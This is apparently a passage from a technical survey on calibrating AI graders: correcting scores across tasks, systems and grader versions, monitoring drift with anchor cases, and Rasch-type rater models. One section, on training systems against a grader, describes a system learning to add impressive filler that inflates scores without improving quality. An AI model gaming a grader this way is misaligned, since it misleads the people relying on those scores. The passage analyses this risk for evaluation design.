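A correction fitted to an audit sample estimates the average reference label at each score, E[y | j]. Using it on new cases assumes that this average is the same for them. If answers that scored 3 in the audit had an average reference label of 4, answers that score 3 later must also average 4. The distribution of scores can change. If this assumption holds, the correction will still be right at every score even when a new batch contains twice as many 3s as the audit sample.

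### A new mix of cases or a new relation

The mix of cases matters when answers with the same score deserve different marks. In an earlier example, a grader gave 4 to long answers that deserved 3.5 and to short ones that deserved 4.5. The correction left the score at 4 because the two kinds were equally common. On a new task where 80 percent of these answers are long, they deserve 3.7 on average. The grader's errors on each kind of answer are the same as before, so an evaluator who knows the lengths can update the correction without new labels. The evaluator weights each long answer in the audit sample by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each short one by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, then fits the line again.

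Reweighting needs an audit sample that contains every kind of case in the new task. Afrin and Shihab weighted old cases by how closely their questions resembled the new ones. This cut the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256 in a simulation where the weights had to matter, but made no difference on real tasks. A simple classifier could nearly always tell from the wording which task a question came from, so hardly any old cases were similar enough to the new ones to receive extra weight.

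The relation itself changes when the same kind of answer, with the same score, deserves a different mark than before. Afrin and Shihab prove that unlabelled data can't reveal this change, using two hypothetical cases. In both, all the answers on a new task look alike and receive the same score, but 25 percent of them are correct in one case and 75 percent in the other. Without labels, the data are identical, so any method has to return the same probability in both cases. A probability of 0.5 is off by 0.25 in each case, and any other probability is off by more in one of them.

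### New tasks

Afrin and Shihab also measured how well corrections carry over in practice. Thirteen graders judged answers on eight tasks, including school mathematics, reading comprehension, summarisation and programming. For every ordered pair of tasks, the researchers fitted a correction on one and tested it on the other, which gave 1,176 transfers. The table covers the main set of 448 transfers, from eight of the graders. These graders' stated probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.414 before correction.

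| Correction | Labels used for fitting | Improvement in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope only | 24 from one old task | 0.147 | 13% |
| Slope and intercept | 24 from one old task | 0.052 | 34% |
| Slope only | 168 from seven old tasks | 0.163 | 17% |
| Slope only | 16 from the new task | 0.171 | 9% |
| Slope and intercept | 16 from the new task | 0.136 | 12% |

Sixteen labels from the new task helped more than 168 from old ones. However, the three slope-only corrections differ little in their scores, and much of their improvement was possible because the starting probabilities were very poor. Stating 0.5 for every answer gives a Brier score of 0.25, far better than the starting score of 0.414. The slope-only correction from one old task left an average score of 0.267, still slightly worse than 0.25. Most of its benefit probably came from pulling extreme probabilities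 towards 0.5, which is fairly safe on any task.

An intercept is riskier to carry over to a new task, probably because it reflects the old task's share of correct answers, though Afrin and Shihab do not test this explanation. In about 20 percent of the fits on old tasks, the slope fell to almost zero, so the correction gave every answer a probability close to the old task's share of correct answers. If that share was 90 percent and only 30 percent of the new answers are correct, giving every answer a probability of 0.9 results in a Brier score of 0.57.

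Most of the damage must come from the change of task rather than from estimating two numbers with only 24 labels, because the same correction did much better with 16 labels from the new task. Fitting on an old task instead of the new one made the slope-only correction worse by 0.024 and the correction with an intercept worse by 0.084.

Afrin and Shihab tried a method that estimates the new share of correct answers from unlabelled scores and adjusts the correction to match. It helped in simulations where only that share had changed. On real tasks, it made the Brier score worse than no correction in 49 percent of transfers, so the relation between scores and correctness must have changed in other ways too.

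Corrections taken from an old task did more harm to better graders. Four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters started from a Brier score of 0.299, and applying a slope and intercept from an old task made 55 percent of their transfers worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started from 0.232, and the same kind of correction worsened its score by 0.052 on average. Using 16 labels from the new task lowered the score by 0.052 and made no transfer worse. The Claude result comes from one grader and 56 transfers, but the pattern makes sense, because a correction is more likely to do harm when the probabilities are already good.

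The study has other limits. The eight main graders had 1 to 7 billion parameters, and the answers came from two even smaller models, with only 40 answers per task. All the labels were automatic, and a small language model decided most of the labels for summaries. The exact figures may therefore not apply to a current grader checked against experts.

The difference in the share of correct answers between two tasks poorly predicted whether a correction would transfer. In the main set, the correlation between this difference and the change in Brier score was 0.25, with a 95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.55. With answers from the second model, it was 0.09. A correction can fail even when the shares are identical. Suppose a grader states 0.25 for half the answers and 0.75 for the rest, and is perfectly calibrated on the old task. If 75 percent of the low-scored answers and 25 percent of the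 high-scored ones are correct on the new task, half the answers are correct on both tasks, but every stated probability on the new task is off by 0.5. Afrin and Shihab also built a formal test that rejects a correction only when it has certainly failed. With 1,024 labels per task, the test caught 13 percent of the failures. Labels from a new task are better used to fit a new correction than to test the old one.

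Corrections to ordinary scores have the same problem. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) describes a method that learns how a grader's verdicts differ from the distribution of human ones. In a preliminary test on seven benchmarks with five-level ratings, the method carried over poorly from one benchmark to another. Its error, measured by an extension of the Brier score to ordered grades, was 0.473 with a correction learned on the same benchmark and 0.850 with one learned on another. A simpler recalibration carried over better, with an error of 0.732. Both still improved on the raw grades.

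A grader's severity depends on the task. Sunkavalli found that the models' severity relative to people shifted by −0.84 to +0.42 human standard deviations from the Brazilian essays to the English ones. Those collections differ in many ways, but severity also shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations when the models were asked to give the same Brazilian essays one overall mark instead of five separate marks. The intercept therefore needs to be re-estimated when the rubric changes, even if the essays and the grader stay the same.

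### New systems under test

An evaluator can reuse a Rogan–Gladen correction for a new system only if the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler tested this by having a grader pass or fail the reasoning of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions. The grader did not see the final answers.

On biology questions, Mistral Large passed 99 percent of Qwen's good answers but only 75 percent of Gemma's. It rejected only 40 percent of Qwen's bad answers and 35 percent of Gemma's. Youden's J was therefore 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The table shows several estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only.

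| Method | Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw pass rates already put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the error in the gap. A shared correction stretches the difference between two pass rates by 1/J, which never changes the sign if J is positive. If the grader ranks two models in the wrong order, the correction therefore keeps that order and widens the gap.

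If A is the new system, B is the one that supplied the labels, and π is A's true pass rate, reusing B's rates changes A's corrected pass rate by

[π × (sensitivity for A − sensitivity for B) − (1 − π) × (specificity for A − specificity for B)] / J for B

Gemma's true pass rate was 76.6 percent, so the formula predicts an error of about −46 points, almost all of it from the difference in sensitivity. The actual shared estimate was 24 percent, an error of −52 points.

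Correcting each model separately removed the confident mistake, but neither method gave a good answer. The Rogan–Gladen interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right, but its interval excluded the true value. It used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two models.

Checking whether J differs between systems detects only the worst cases, and a difference too small to detect can still change the result of a close comparison. On mathematics questions, Mistral Large's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0.

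For numerical scores, *Causal Judge Evaluation* proposes a test for each new system. The evaluator labels some of the system's answers and checks whether the average difference between the label, y, and the corrected score is zero. A correction fitted on one system passed this test for three others but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose corrected scores were much too high. All the systems answered the same prompts, so different questions can't explain the failure. The unhelpful system's style of answering had changed how scores related to labels. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels, so the experiment does not show how well the corrected scores would match human labels.

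If the errors left after correction have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the test with 50 labels will usually detect an average error of 0.25 points but often miss one of 0.1 points. A correction can also pass because errors in different score ranges cancel out, unless the evaluator repeats the check within bands of scores.

A correction can also account for known differences between systems. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method that corrects for many overlapping groups of answers at once, such as those from the grader's own model family. The method reduced miscalibration within groups on comparisons of paired answers. Labels from familiar systems can still be a poor guide to correcting grades for a system that writes unlike any of them.

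### Selecting by score and training against the grader

Developers use grades to choose outputs as well as to measure them, and choosing by score does not spoil a correct regression of y on j. Suppose reference scores on a 100-point scale have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and an unbiased grader adds scatter with the same standard deviation. The regression is then

predicted y = 30 + 0.5j

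Outputs that score 80 deserve 70 on average. If a developer keeps only those, the grader's scores will be 10 points too high on average, although it has no bias overall. The regression still gives the right answer, because it describes what outputs with a score of 80 deserve, and discarding the others doesn't change that. In symbols, E[y | j, selected] = E[y | j] whenever selection depends on j alone.

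Subtracting the grader's average bias would change nothing here, since that bias is zero. Regressing j on y fails too, because at every level of quality, a sample chosen for high scores contains disproportionately many items that the grader overrated by chance.

The rule fails if selection uses anything besides the score that is related to quality. In the earlier example, a developer who keeps only the longest of the answers that scored 4 is left with answers that deserve 3.5. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers to each question can also cause a small error, because an answer that wins with 80 tends to come from a harder question than one that loses with 80, and may deserve a lower score. If only the top 1 in 1,000 outputs are kept, their scores may be higher than any in the audit sample, and nobody has checked that the relation is still a straight line at those scores.

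Training a system against the grader is different because it changes the outputs. Suppose the system learns to add impressive filler that raises every score by 10 points and leaves average true quality at 60. The average score is now 70, the old regression predicts 65, and every prediction is 5 points too high. Now suppose instead that training raises average true quality to 70 and the grader responds as before. The average score and prediction are the same as in the first case, but the predictions are now 5 points too low because the regression still pulls scores towards the old average. The scores have the same mean and spread in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires labels for the trained system's outputs.

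Little direct evidence shows how quickly corrected grades become unreliable when a system is optimized against them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) cites Gao and colleagues as evidence that systems can exploit imperfect graders. In Zhang and Yang's own experiment, six rounds of revising research proposals against a grader gave no detectable advantage over generic revision. But that comparison had only 20 pairs, and revision applies much weaker pressure than training, so the result gives little reassurance about a system trained on thousands of grades.

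### New grader versions

Replacing the grader with a newer version also changes j, often by a lot. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of old and new models on the Brazilian essays. The table shows the change in average score on the 1,000-point scale and the 90 percent interval for the change in quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the human scores.

| Old and new version | Change in average score | Change in kappa |
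|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five shifts were larger than chance could explain. They went in both directions, even within the Sonnet family, so a developer can't assume that newer graders are harsher. Some of the change could come from the software of the commercial platform that ran the models. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 and kept its old correction, its students would appear to get worse by 133 points, or 0.74 of the standard deviation of the human scores.

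A new grader version takes less work to correct for than a new task or system, because the existing human labels can be reused. The evaluator runs the new version on the audit sample and refits the correction. In Sunkavalli's simulations, doing this with 100 essays removed the 133-point drop on average, and the error in any one refit was usually within 13 points.

Refitting the correction repairs a shift, but a new grader version can also rank answers differently or stop distinguishing between them. Zhang and Yang separated these problems by running three pairs of open-weight models on the same 300 research proposals. They controlled the model files, so the platform could not have caused the changes.

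Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, on both weak and strong proposals. A correction fitted to 40 or more proposals typically removed at least three quarters of the change in the average.

Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations harsher than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, so adding the same constant to every score cannot correct the difference. A straight line from old scores to new ones explained less than 8 percent of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed, so the two versions differed in more than how widely they spread their scores. Gemma 4 may well be the better grader, since on test proposals with known flaws it scored flawed and sound proposals almost four standard deviations apart, compared with one for Gemma 3. Even so, a correction fitted to Gemma 3 would be wrong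 for Gemma 4.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score. Correcting the scores cannot recover differences between proposals that scored the same. Someone reading the model's comments would not have noticed the failure, because the comments were specific to each proposal and the number of defects listed still separated sound from flawed work. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread, and the model did not have this problem when it graded code reviews.

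Changes in ranking matter when scores are used for selection. When Zhang and Yang took the top 30 percent of proposals, switching versions replaced 37 percent of the selection for Qwen, 39 percent for Gemma and 59 percent for Mistral. Much of the change for Qwen and Mistral was random variation, because running the same version twice also changes the selection. Compared with a rerun, the new version replaced an additional 12 percentage points of the selection for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

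One proposal is to check a new grader version on about 48 cases before using it. If more than half the scores are identical, the version should not be used. If the ranking changes more than it does between reruns, the old outputs should be graded again. If only the level of the scores has moved, a correction is enough. Under these rules, which were fixed in advance, a switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 called for a correction. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations harsher on the 48 cases but 0.73 harsher on the wider pool, probably because the 48 included specially constructed examples. A correction based on the 48 cases cut the share of proposals that crossed the pass mark from 33 to 19 percent. Estimating the size of the correction from a random audit sample would be safer.

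### Monitoring a grader for changes

A provider may change a grader without announcing it. An evaluator can catch this by regrading a fixed set of *anchor* cases from time to time and comparing the new scores with the stored ones, which requires no human labels. Sunkavalli simulated this with 20 essays and a t-test on the differences. The test detected four of the five version changes at least 86 percent of the time, with a false alarm rate of 4 to 6 percent. Detecting the 19-point change in Opus took about 100 essays. Watching for a fall in kappa instead took more essays and would not have measured the size of the shift, which is necessary for the new correction. These tests reused scores Sunkavalli had already collected, so nobody has yet tried the monitor on a live system.

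The false alarm rate applies to a single check. Across 20 independent checks, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. In simulations in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), repeating a standard test after every new observation raised a false alarm on 75 percent of streams in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the gap between grader and human label has changed. The stake starts at 1, and there is one bet each time the grader rescores an anchor. If the grader hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the stake has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. Li ran ten such series at once, one for harsher and one for more lenient scores on each of five criteria, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10 percent, however long the monitoring lasts.

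Small changes still take many anchors to detect. Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which moved scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one regraded for every five new answers, the monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 answers. With 50 anchors and one regraded for every 20 new answers, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs.

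Anchors also help to explain a fall in a system's scores, which could mean that the system got worse or that the grader got harsher. The system can't affect the anchors, so only a change in the grader can move their scores. Li attributes the fall to the grader if the alarm on the anchors' scores goes off before the alarm on the system's scores, or soon afterwards. When Li made the grader harsher by 0.25, this rule was right in all 60 runs with 200 frequently regraded anchors. With 50 anchors regraded a quarter as often, the alarm on the system's scores usually went off long before the one on the anchors, and the rule wrongly attributed the fall to the system in 48 of the 60 runs.

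## The many-facet Rasch model: separating severity from quality

When different graders score different outputs, a low average score can mean weak outputs or harsh graders. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which John Linacre published in 1989, estimates every grader's severity and every output's quality together. It uses only the scores, whereas the corrections described so far compare each grader with reference labels. It extends the Rasch model, in which the log-odds of a correct answer equal a person's ability minus the question's difficulty. A facet is anything that can affect a score, such as the output, the criterion or the grader.

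### From log-odds to scores

The model describes each step up the rating scale:

log-odds of score k over score k − 1 = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

Here θ is the output's latent quality, δ is the criterion's difficulty, ρ is the grader's severity, and τₖ is the threshold between scores k − 1 and k. All four are in logits.

Suppose a five-point scale has thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. An output has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the grader is severe, with ρ = 1. Then θ − δ − ρ = 0, and the log-odds of a 2 over a 1 are 0 − (−1.5) = 1.5, so a 2 is e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 times as likely as a 1. Repeating this for each step gives the scores 1 to 5 relative weights of about 1, 4.5, 7.4, 4.5 and 1. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the probabilities in the table. The lenient grader in the table has ρ = −1.

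| Score | Lenient grader | Severe grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.1% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 24% |
| 3 | 8% | 40% |
| 4 | 35% | 24% |
| 5 | 57% | 5% |
| Average score | 4.48 | 3.00 |

At every step, the lenient grader's odds of giving the higher score are e², or 7.4, times the severe grader's. But the gap in points varies with quality. It is about 1.5 points for this output but only 0.2 for one with a quality of 4, because neither grader can score above 5. Adding a constant to the severe grader's scores would not account for this variation.

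### How the model separates the two

Pass or fail verdicts show most clearly how severity can be estimated without knowing quality. With two levels, the odds of a pass are e^(θ − δ − ρ). If graders A and B judge the same output independently, then

chance that only A passes it / chance that only B passes it = e^(severity of B − severity of A)

When evaluators A and B judge the same outputs on the same criteria, quality and criterion difficulty cancel out of the ratio of outputs only A passes to outputs only B passes. If A alone passes 60 outputs and B alone passes 20, the ratio is 3, so B is more severe by about ln 3, or 1.1 logits. Outputs on which they agree don't affect this comparison.

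With more graders and levels, software such as Linacre's Facets searches for the parameter values that make the observed scores most probable. *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2021) instead uses a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior distribution for each parameter and updates it with the scores.

The scores determine only the differences between parameters. Adding 1 to every θ and every ρ leaves the predictions unchanged, so the analyst has to fix a zero point. Eckes and Jin set the average severity to zero, so the analyst still needs reference labels to detect leniency that the whole panel shares.

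Comparisons between graders also need *linkage*, or overlap in who scored what. Suppose graders A and B score one batch of outputs, and C and D score another. Adding 1 to the severity of C and D, and 1 to the quality of every output in their batch, changes no prediction, so we can't tell from the scores whether C and D are harsher than A and B, or whether their batch was better.

Large datasets can have this problem too. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, a study of a British medical exam, analysed 142,030 marks that were all connected. Yet the marks from two of the exam rounds, taken alone, fell into 19 unconnected groups.

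Linkage doesn't require every rater to score every essay. In one of Eckes and Jin's datasets, 88 percent of the possible ratings were missing. Two raters marked each essay, and one rater also marked two of the essays assigned to each of the other 17 raters. Linkage is usually easy with AI graders because every grader can score every output.

### Thresholds and centrality

The thresholds can differ between graders, which lets the model describe centrality separately from severity. A score of 3 is more likely than a 2 when θ − δ − ρ is above τ₃, and more likely than a 4 when it is below τ₄. So 3 is the most likely score between those two thresholds, and moving them apart makes 3 the most likely score for a wider range of outputs. The table compares the earlier thresholds with a set twice as far apart.

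| θ − δ − ρ | Average score, original thresholds | Average score, wide thresholds | Chance of a 3, original | Chance of a 3, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.52 | 2.02 | 8% | 21% |
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 40% | 56% |
| 2 | 4.48 | 3.98 | 8% | 21% |

Widely spaced thresholds therefore indicate centrality. They shrink the gap between the weak and the strong output by a third, from 2.96 points to 1.96. One sentence in Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish mistakenly links avoidance of the extreme scores to closely spaced thresholds. The error doesn't affect their results, because they measure centrality by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds and correctly treat a larger value as more central.

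Spacing can vary a lot. In *A latent scale model to minimize subjectivity*, a study of people who rate turfgrass by eye, the width of a single score ranged from 0.07 to 4.76 logits across seven testing sites.

Eckes and Jin used a version of the model, developed by Jin and Wang, that multiplies all of a rater's thresholds by a single number, ω. A value above 1 means centrality, and a value below 1 means extremity. In the first of two sets of ratings they analyzed from a German writing exam, ω ranged from 0.69 to 1.44 among 18 trained raters. Two of these raters had nearly the same severity (0.03 and −0.20) but ω values of 1.27 and 0.82, so their severity estimates alone would not have shown this difference.

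The highest estimate is also the least certain. That rater averaged 4.52 on a scale from 2 to 5 and gave almost only 4s and 5s, so the ratings provided little evidence about the lower thresholds.

These raters also differed widely in severity, by about 4.5 logits in the version without ω. Training doesn't always bring raters as close together as it did for the English essays in Sunkavalli's audit.

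### Checking the fit

Fit statistics compare each score with the model's expected score. The difference, divided by its expected standard deviation, is a standardised residual. A grader's *outfit* is the average of the squared standardised residuals. *Infit* is the sum of the squared raw differences divided by the sum of their expected variances. Both should be close to 1. Higher values mean the grader is more erratic than the model predicts, and lower values mean the scores vary too little around the predictions.

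A few unexpected scores can dominate outfit. In the first example, suppose the lenient grader gives a 4 to an output with a quality of 4, for which the model's expected score is 4.97. The grader's score is less than one point below that, but the squared standardised residual is about 32. Infit gives such scores less weight.

A rater can fit the model well and still give inaccurate scores. A harsh but consistent rater has an infit near 1 because ρ accounts for the harshness. Low infit can indicate centrality, but Eckes and Jin note that halo, randomness and a restricted range of scores also affect it. They describe a better check, the correlation between a rater's expected scores and residuals. It is negative for a central rater, who scores good work lower than expected and weak work higher.

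### Fifteen raters and 19 summarisers

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (February 2026) applied the model to the public summary ratings described at the start. The 15 raters had used seven-point scales to score summaries of 639 news articles for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 summarisers: 17 versions of language models, human writers, and a rule that copies an article's first three sentences.

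T5 had the highest average rating of the language models, followed by one trained on human-written summaries and one trained with human feedback. Adjusting the ratings for severity and centrality moved two models trained with human feedback to the top, ahead of T5 and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some summarisers had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them.

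The analysis doesn't support that conclusion, because it fitted the model separately to each summariser. Suppose one fit gives a summariser's outputs an average quality of 1 and its raters an average severity of 0. An average quality of 2 and severity of 1 would predict the same ratings. High severity in one fit could therefore mean harsh raters or poor summaries. Distinguishing these explanations requires a link between the fits, such as holding each rater's severity constant across summarisers, and the study doesn't describe one. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried a joint model that included the summariser as a facet, but the data could not identify its parameters.

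Severity is unlikely to explain the new ranking for two other reasons. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater would have lowered every summariser's average by a similar amount. The ranking also began to change in a simpler statistical model with no rater terms, where a system trained with human feedback already moved up to second among the language models.

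Linking the fits through shared raters might be possible, but the link would be imprecise if they had few raters in common. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* notes that missing ratings generally make both the estimates and the links between tests less accurate. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept.

Comparisons between raters within one fit are more reliable. Rater 10 was severe and had widely spaced thresholds for many summarisers. However, Rater 10 was one of only three raters who did not give mostly top marks, and we can't determine from the model whether Rater 10 was too harsh or the majority was too generous.

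### Nine models on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol (August 2026) avoided the problem of separate zero points by fixing the scale in advance. They used social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, from whether a comment is respectful to whether it calls for genocide. Here θ is a comment's hatefulness, and a severe rater is less likely to call a given comment hateful. They first fitted the Rasch model to the human ratings, then kept each comment's θ and each question's δ fixed while estimating the severities and thresholds of nine language models.

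All nine models were more likely to flag comments than the median person. Their severity ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, so for any comment and question, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers were about three times GPT-5.4's.

These severities are averages over the ten questions. To see whether they hold for each question, Sachdeva and Boudol added *interaction terms*, an extra severity for each pairing of a model with a question. Of the 90 terms, 30 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about five at the 5 percent level or nine at the 10 percent level. Every model applied the general label "hate speech" even more readily than its overall severity predicted. On dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models were mostly more reluctant than predicted.

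One comment described violence against disabled people. About 88 percent of both people and models labeled it violent, but 75 percent of people and only 11 percent of models labeled it a call for genocide. Adding a single constant to make the models less likely to flag would widen this gap.

The models also had trouble with the answer levels. Thresholds should rise with each level, and if they don't, some level is never the most likely answer. On a three-level scale with thresholds at 1 and −1, in that order, an output with θ − δ − ρ = 0 has a 42 percent chance of each extreme and only a 16 percent chance of the middle level. The usual remedy is to merge levels, as *Assessment of Testifying Ability in Preschool Children* did after finding disordered thresholds on three of four scales.

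When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a scale to the models' answers alone, the thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide were badly disordered. Yet the models agreed well about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that graders can agree on an answer without using the levels as a graded scale. The genocide question is a weaker example, because alpha was only 0.55. The problem also affects human graders, since the dataset's creators had already reduced all three questions to two levels to make the human scale work.

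### Do people and models find the same cases hard?

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (October 2026), Cong, Hahn and colleagues used the Rasch model to look for cases that remain hard to grade after adjusting for severity. Eight people and 17 small open-weight language models scored 1,600 news summaries on coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Cong and colleagues fitted the Rasch model separately to the people's scores and the language models' scores. For each summary and criterion, they then calculated the average distance between the actual and expected scores, which they called *residual hardness*.

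Human and model estimates correlated at 0.37 for summary quality but only 0.15 for residual hardness. With just the three human experts and the seven largest models, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was still low for hardness, at 0.09.

Separate fits are less of a problem here than in the ranking of summarisers, because adding a constant to every quality estimate doesn't change a correlation. A combined fit also gave a weak correlation for hardness (0.17). But some of the weakness may be noise, because each hardness value averages only 8 or 17 scores. The study doesn't report how reliable these values are.

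The differences between criteria are more informative. A case counted as hard if its residual hardness was above the median for its group. By this measure, 75 percent of the consistency judgments were hard for the models and 51 percent were hard for the people. For coherence, the figures were 35 and 57 percent. Consistency requires checking a summary against its source, which may be difficult for models with at most 14 billion parameters, and larger graders may do better. The study also can't test for disordered thresholds, because its fitting method forced them into order.

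### Halo

A grader shows *halo* when one overall impression influences its scores on every criterion. For example, a grader scoring accuracy and clarity might set each score halfway between the correct score for that criterion and the average of the two correct scores.

| Answer | Correct accuracy | Correct clarity | Graded accuracy | Graded clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
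| C | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The grader has no average bias on either criterion, so there is no shift to remove. The best linear correction for accuracy has a slope of 1.2, which turns A's 5 into 5.4 and B's 4 into 4.2, though both deserve 5. No other line can fix this, because A and B need different corrections for a reason that isn't visible in the accuracy score.

In this example, the formula 1.5 × graded accuracy − 0.5 × graded clarity can recover the correct accuracy. Estimating such a formula requires reference labels for each criterion, and applying it would magnify any scatter in the scores.

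Good essays are often good in several ways, so high correlations between scores on different criteria don't prove halo. Sunkavalli therefore fitted the Rasch model and measured the correlation between a grader's residuals on different criteria. For the Brazilian essays, these correlations averaged 0.26 across the twelve models and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

It is unclear whether models show more halo than people. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that they do, but it used Brazilian essays for the models and English essays for the people. A later comparison on two sets of English essays suggested that models show less. On the first set, the median model had a correlation of 0.19, while the trained raters had correlations of 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the median model had a correlation of 0.37, while the trained raters had 0.53 and 0.59.

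The same people had scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted their ratings without the models' scores. The jump is likely because the models' scores dominate the quality estimates in a joint fit. If a person likes an essay more than the models do, all of that person's residuals for the essay rise together, which looks like halo even if the person judged each criterion separately.

Preventing halo is simpler than correcting for it. When Sunkavalli asked for each criterion in a separate request, the median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six models tested. Rao and Callison-Burch also had their language models judge one criterion at a time to avoid halo, citing research on the effect in human ratings that goes back to 1920.

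### Objections to the model

The formula adds severity to the other terms, so it assumes that a grader is equally severe, in logits, towards every output and on every criterion. The interaction terms in Sachdeva and Boudol's study contradict this, as does Sunkavalli's breakdown of the variance in the Brazilian scores. Differences in the models' overall severity accounted for 16.7 percent of that variance, and disagreements about particular essays for 14.3 percent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) also argues that constant severity may be unrealistic, and notes that standard models assume a rater's severity and consistency don't depend on the order of the work.

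The assumption of a single quality dimension is also open to doubt. If the same graders score two outputs on the same criteria, outputs with equal totals always get the same θ, so a fluent but false summary can get the same θ as a clumsy but accurate one. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish checked this assumption and found that scores on their four criteria moved together closely, with an average internal consistency of 0.85 out of a maximum of 1. But halo would produce the same pattern, so this check can't show that the criteria measure one quality.

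Supporters of Rasch measurement reply that the data should fit the model, not the other way round. Sachdeva and Boudol base this on *invariance*, the principle that a measuring instrument should work the same way whoever uses it and whatever they measure. If grader A is harsher than B on some outputs and more lenient on others, no single number describes the difference between them. Extra parameters would describe the inconsistency without making the grades comparable. On this view, poor fit is a reason to rewrite a question, merge its levels or examine a rater.

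This argument is good while a rubric is still in development. It is a weaker defence of the resulting scores, because graders who share a mistake can fit the model perfectly, and dropping questions that fit badly may remove something that matters. An evaluator whose scores are already fixed can't rewrite the rubric, and may do better with a model that has more parameters, such as one that estimates each grader's scatter separately.

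## Models that give each grader its own bias and scatter

Some graders are more erratic than others, but the standard many-facet Rasch model has no parameter for this. It sets the log-odds of each step up the scale to θ − δ − ρ − τₖ, so when quality θ rises by 1, the log-odds of each step rise by 1 for every grader. A careless grader's scores should follow quality less closely than a careful one's. Infit and outfit can flag an erratic grader, but the model still gives that grader's scores as much weight as anyone else's.

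### A bias and a spread for each rater

Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, split a rating into two steps. Every answer has an *ideal rating* ξ, the score that a perfectly reliable rater with no bias would give. A real rater's score falls somewhere around it:

chance of score k ∝ exp(−(k − ξ − φ)² / (2ψ²))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probability of each score is its value on the right-hand side divided by the sum of those values over all scores on the scale. These probabilities form a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. The rater's bias is φ and the rater's spread is ψ. A severe rater has a negative φ, which is the reverse of the sign convention for ρ in the Rasch model.

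The table applies the formula to two raters of a Florida mathematics test for fifth-graders. Rater 13 had a φ of −0.07 and a ψ of 0.43, and Rater 16 had a φ of −0.25 and a ψ of 0.72. The answer being rated has an ideal rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Score | Rater 13 | Rater 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.1% | 3% |
| 1 | 9% | 32% |
| 2 | 87% | 52% |
| 3 | 4% | 12% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | under 1% |
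| Average score | 1.95 | 1.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.35 | 0.72 |

The averages differ by only 0.2 points, but Rater 16 misses the ideal rating almost four times as often. The evidence is also stronger for a difference in spread than for a difference in bias, because the 95 percent intervals for ψ are far apart (0.37 to 0.49 and 0.65 to 0.79), while those for φ overlap.

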